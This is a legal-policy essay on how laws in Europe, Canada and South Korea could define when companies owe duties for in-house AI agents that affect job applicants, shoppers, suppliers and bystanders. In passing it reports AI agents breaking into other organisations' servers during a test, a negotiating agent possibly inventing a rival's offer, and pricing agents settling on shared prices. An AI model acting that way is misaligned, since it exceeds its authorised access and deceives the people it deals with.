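The AI convention of the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This test doesn't depend on whether the system was sold, so it applies to in-house agents as well as bought ones.

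However, the convention binds states, so a rejected applicant would normally need a national law that gives her rights against the retailer. The convention is also stricter about governments than about companies. A state that joins must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other companies, the state only has to address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the different treatment of public and private users to the convention's negotiation at the Council of Europe.

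The remedies are close to what an outsider needs. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, states must ensure that someone documents the system and how it is used. Where appropriate, affected people must get enough information to contest a decision, and they must be able to complain to an authority.

The convention also deals well with tests that go wrong. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The AI developers whose models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 could not claim this exemption just because they had planned a closed test, since it depends on what the test could do. But the intrusion would still have to threaten a human right, which is easier to show if the model downloads people's private data than if it only slows down a server.

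The same limit applies to the retailer's agents. Screening can interfere with an applicant's rights to equality and privacy, but charging a shopper €20 extra for a lamp or paying the candle maker a low price probably doesn't interfere with any human right.

### How Canada scores impact

Canada's federal government has a detailed method for measuring effects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to assess a system and publish the result before putting it into operation. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions, whether they built the system or bought it. The directive does not apply to private companies.

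The trigger is an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The department then calculates a score, which determines how much it has to do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the method:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, for up to 169 points.
2. It answers 41 questions about its consultations and safeguards, for up to 77 points.
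3. If it gets at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score.
4. It converts the result into a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a department wants to screen job applications with a system that gets 90 out of 169 points for risk, or 53%, which is Level III. If the system gets 61 points for safeguards, or 79% of those available, its risk score stays the same. One more point for safeguards would take it past 80% and reduce its risk score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II.

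The directive requires more human involvement and more demanding peer review at higher levels. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review from Level II up, by at least one expert at Levels II and III.

Only 52 of the 169 risk points in the scoring come from the section on impact, fewer than the 55 for data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no other risk points would score 31%, or Level II, although a system that dangerous would normally score points elsewhere too. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they can't answer. On questions about risk, a department that hasn't investigated a possible harm can therefore get a lower risk score than one that has found it.

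Publication partly makes up for this, because outsiders can read what the department expected and compare it with what happened. The directive also counts businesses, not just individuals, among the government's clients, and the assessment considers their economic interests, which would help suppliers.

### Users and affected persons in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took full effect on 22 January 2026, combines an effects test with a list of areas of use. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed area. One listed area is evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions. The Act also applies to systems abroad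 if they affect users or markets in Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

The Act protects job applicants less than one might expect. It distinguishes affected persons, such as applicants, from "users", who receive an AI product or service. According to a summary from the Taiwanese university NYCU, affected persons should receive clear and meaningful explanations. But the Act's more specific duties, such as giving notice that a service runs on high-impact AI, mostly protect users.

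According to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the science ministry's guidelines treat an employer that buys a hiring tool as only a user. If the retailer buys a screening tool, the vendor has to protect the retailer, but the retailer has no corresponding duty to protect the applicant. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim also places users outside the Act's regulatory scope.

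If the retailer builds its own agent, it may have no role under the Act. It develops AI without providing it to anyone, and it isn't a user because it hasn't received the agent from a vendor. The lawyer Kang Ji-won described a similar problem at a seminar in November. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports Kang's example of a lender that screens loan applications with its own AI. The lender could argue that it doesn't have to tell applicants it uses AI, because it provides loans and not AI. Kang wanted lawmakers to rule out this reading, but did not claim it was correct.

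A court could reject the ministry's interpretation. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, and Park thinks the Act's wording better fits companies that use AI than those that resell it. For now, the main provision for affected persons is an impact assessment. Companies only have to make an effort to carry it out, and the ministry can't fine them if they don't. The guidelines also treat hiring as high-impact only when it is fully automated.

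The ministry narrowed the Act because it feared burdening companies across the whole economy. Park argues that this protects the wrong people, since AI can affect people whether or not they have a contract. Park contrasts this with environmental law, which protects everyone a dangerous product might harm, not just its users.

A presidential committee that includes Park has told the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" in the Act. A working group started drafting amendments in September, and the ministry planned reforms for the last quarter of 2026, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). Changing that word would help the applicant only if the Act also gave duties to the employer. Otherwise the vendor would have to protect someone it never meets, and there would still be no vendor to hold the duty when an employer builds its own agent.

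Brazil may also adopt a general AI law. Park reports that the Senate has approved Bill 2338 of 2023 and that the Chamber of Deputies was reviewing it in 2026. But Canada's proposed broad AI law for companies lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and Colorado narrowed its broad law before it took effect. Legislators may find it easier to pass a short list of duties than a comprehensive law.

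### Company size and contact with a person

Size is another possible trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A company can usually tell from its accounts whether it exceeds a threshold for revenue or research spending. It also stays covered when it changes a model or does not release it, which would avoid many of the doubts about internal models under the EU AI Act.

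A size threshold suits risks that only a few developers can create, but it does not reliably identify which companies might harm a job applicant. A five-person recruitment agency can screen 50,000 people a year, while a steel company with thousands of employees may use agents only to schedule maintenance. A threshold that applies only to AI developers would also not cover the retailer, however large it was.

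Size-based rules also leave open who writes the detailed requirements. Lawfare describes one design, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers. A government agency would supervise the organisation, and developers could appeal its decisions. Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body, or that the body would stifle innovation. Outsiders would also have reason to worry if only developers had a say in the rules.

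A duty can also start when an agent deals with a person. The EU AI Act's disclosure rule works this way, and under the Council of Europe's convention, states should seek similar notices. The company can easily tell when this duty applies, and complying costs little. But the duty doesn't cover an agent that rejects an applicant or overloads a website without contacting anyone.

The table compares the triggers for agents that the retailer builds itself. The last column covers a price-monitoring agent that overloads a website whose owner has no connection with the retailer.

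| Scope trigger | Screening agent | Pricing agent | Negotiating agent | Bystander's website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | No | No | No | No |
| First use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision about a person | Yes | Only if the price counts as a significant decision | Rarely, because most suppliers are companies | No |
| Contact with a person | Only if it talks to applicants | Usually not | Yes, if a person answers | No |
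| Company size | If the retailer is large enough | If the retailer is large enough | If the retailer is large enough | If the retailer is large enough |
| Effect on an outsider | Yes | If financial losses count | If businesses count | Yes, if the retailer could foresee it or finds out |

A duty triggered by first use would cover the cases in every column of the table, but it would also cover minor tools such as the retailer's spellchecker. A law based on first use needs a way to decide which systems matter. The AI Act does this with a list of high-risk uses, which mostly leaves out suppliers and bystanders. A test based on effects on outsiders could include them.

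### What an effects rule has to define

Lawmakers first have to decide **which effects count**. The Council of Europe counts effects on human rights, while Canada's assessment also covers health, economic interests and the environment. A rule that covers economic interests needs limits, because nobody should have to file an assessment for ordinary competition. For example, a rival may lose customers if the retailer's agent finds a cheaper way to sell lamps. The rule could cover decisions about someone, terms set for someone individually and interference with someone's property, but exclude sales lost to a competitor.

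**How large the effect must be** is harder to settle, because agents can cause a few serious losses or many small ones. Suppose one applicant misses out on a job worth €5,000 more than her next best option because of a screening error, while a pricing agent overcharges a million shoppers by €2 each. A threshold of €1,000 per person would cover only the applicant, while a threshold of €1 million in total would cover only the shoppers. To protect both, a rule should apply when an agent crosses either threshold. Probability matters too, and under the Council of Europe's convention, states should consider it along with severity.

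Protecting businesses would help the candle maker, but a rule that protected every business would also let a multinational supplier demand explanations from a small shop. The EU's directive on food suppliers avoids this by comparing the two companies' turnovers. Another option is to protect small businesses that depend on one customer for much of their income.

The company that uses the agent should normally bear the duty. It chose the purpose and has the records, and if the agent was built in-house, there may be no other company to hold responsible. Park would similarly give duties such as impact assessments to the companies that use AI. A model's developer should still have to provide information that only it has, but it can't check how the retailer treats applicants.

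Finally, a company must be able to **know before it uses an agent** whether the rule covers it. In South Korea, a company that provides AI must check in advance whether the AI is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. A regulator could offer the same confirmation for in-house agents and publish a list of clear cases. Companies can make some of these judgements themselves. Kang said some are considering a separate "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers but fall outside the legal category.

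### Almost all software affects someone

A duty triggered by any effect on outsiders could cover even routine software. A spam filter affects a supplier if it hides her invoice, and a spreadsheet affects customers if it gets a late fee wrong. Canada's guide deals with this problem mainly by giving examples. Spam filters, cost calculations from published prices and checks for empty fields on a form are out of scope. Software that filters job applicants is in scope, even if an official makes the final decision, because the guide covers software that either replaces or assists human judgement.

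Such a duty is easier to define for a government, because the term "administrative decision" already limits what the directive covers. Companies have no equivalent concept and make many judgements, such as where to put the lamps in a shop, so a rule for them would need to list the decisions it covers.

Listing the effects that trigger the duty brings back some of the rigidity of the AI Act's high-risk list, but a list of effects can be shorter than a list of uses. One entry, "disrupting someone else's computer system", covers agents that monitor prices, buy goods or test security. A list of uses would need an entry for each, and legislators would have to think of them all in advance.

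### Effects may become known too late

OpenAI did not plan for its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. A duty that began only when they got in would have come too late to prevent it. An effects rule can avoid this problem by covering effects that a company should reasonably foresee, as negligence law does. Canadian departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they must update it if the system's functions or scope change.

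Companies can't foresee every effect of their agents. If the retailer tests its pricing agent in isolation, it may not discover that the agent will stop undercutting a rival's agent once the two compete. The rule therefore needs a second duty that starts when the company learns of an effect, for example to tell the people affected and keep the agent's logs. It also has to require monitoring, or companies will have a reason not to look for effects.

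### The cost to small firms

Assessments have fixed costs that weigh more heavily on small firms. If one costs €5,000, a retailer with 20,000 applicants pays 25 cents per applicant, while a café with 20 pays €250. Korean startups have complained of an undue burden under the AI Basic Act, and Park reports that many were unaware of its requirements or unprepared for them.

A complete exemption for small companies would exempt a small recruitment agency that screens 50,000 people. It is better to base the amount of work required on the agent's effects, as Canada does, and to give small firms a standard form and free tests. Some firms still couldn't afford to check whether their agents discriminate. They could have a person read the applications instead, which would take an afternoon for a café with 20 applicants.

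### Overlap with existing law

Park argues that harms from AI differ between fields and are hard to separate from older harms, so general AI laws tend to duplicate existing rules. Officials who think existing law is sufficient would agree. South Korea's national AI committee adopted a similar principle on 6 November, when it decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher for the Korean parliament, told the November seminar that the Act does too little to compensate victims. But Jung also wanted lawmakers to study the social and economic effects of any new regulation before passing it.

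This objection is strong for job applicants, who can already use discrimination and data protection law, but much weaker for the candle maker and the website owner. A new rule could also treat compliance with an equivalent duty as enough, as the Korean Act does for some of its requirements.

Sometimes changing the older law would be better. Extending the EU's rules for food suppliers to candles would limit how late the retailer could pay. That would probably help the candle maker more than any notice about AI. But when laws are amended one at a time, someone has to notice each gap, and the outsiders it leaves unprotected may have little political influence.

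### An illustrative rule

The following text is only an illustration of how these choices could fit together. The amounts are examples.

> This rule applies to a company that uses an AI agent in its business if it knows, or should reasonably foresee, that the agent will significantly affect an outsider, regardless of who built the agent or whether anyone sold it. An agent significantly affects an outsider if it (a) materially influences a decision about a person's work, credit, housing, education or health care; (b) sets individual prices for consumers, and the extra amounts some of them pay could exceed €1 million a year in total; (c) selects or negotiates with a small business that earns at least 30% of its income from the company; or (d) enters, changes or disrupts someone else's property or computer system without permission. Losing a sale to a competitor, or paying a price that everyone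 pays, is not a significant effect. Before using the agent, the company must record the agent's purpose and likely effects, test for those effects, and repeat these steps after any significant change. If it cannot tell whether an effect is significant, it must treat it as significant. A company with fewer than ten employees may use the regulator's standard form and tests. While using the agent, the company must monitor it, keep its logs for four years, tell affected outsiders that it uses the agent, and name a person who can explain and correct what the agent does. It must report an effect under (d) to the outsider within three days of learning of it. If the company has not kept the required records, a court may presume that the agent caused the effect. A company that fulfils an equivalent duty under another law does not have to repeat the work.

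**Screening.** Paragraph 2(a) covers the screening agent even if a recruiter approves every rejection. The retailer would have to test the agent before using it, and an applicant would learn that an agent assessed her and whom to ask about it. From December 2027, much of this would duplicate the EU's AI Act, but the duty would also cover agents already in use by then, which may otherwise stay outside the Act's high-risk rules for years. The presumption in paragraph 5 would help an applicant whose score the retailer had deleted, but she would still have to prove that the rejection was unlawful.

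**Pricing.** In the earlier lamp example, the agent took an extra €400 from every 100 shoppers. At that rate, it would reach €1 million after 250,000 shoppers, so the rule would cover a large online shop but not a small one. Shoppers would learn that prices were individual and could ask for an explanation, but the retailer could still charge those prices. The rule also wouldn't apply if two shops' agents learned to keep everyone's price at €50. Competition law would still have to deal with that problem, because a duty to assess every price increase would be unworkable.

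The rule would cover the retailer's negotiations with the candle maker if she earned 70% of her income from the retailer, but not with a supplier that earned only 5% there. The retailer may not know these percentages, so it would have to ask its small suppliers. If the rule applied, the retailer would have to explain what its agent did, and the candle maker could find out whether the agent had invented a rival's offer. She would still have no right to the extra 20 cents a candle that the agent was authorised to pay.

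**The bystander.** The retailer should foresee that an agent monitoring thousands of websites might overload some of them, so paragraph 3 would require it to test how many requests the agent sends before using it. If a site still went down, the retailer would have to tell the owner within three days of finding out, but it might never find out. Requiring agents to identify their operator whenever they visit a website would help the owner sooner, and it wouldn't depend on anyone estimating the effects.
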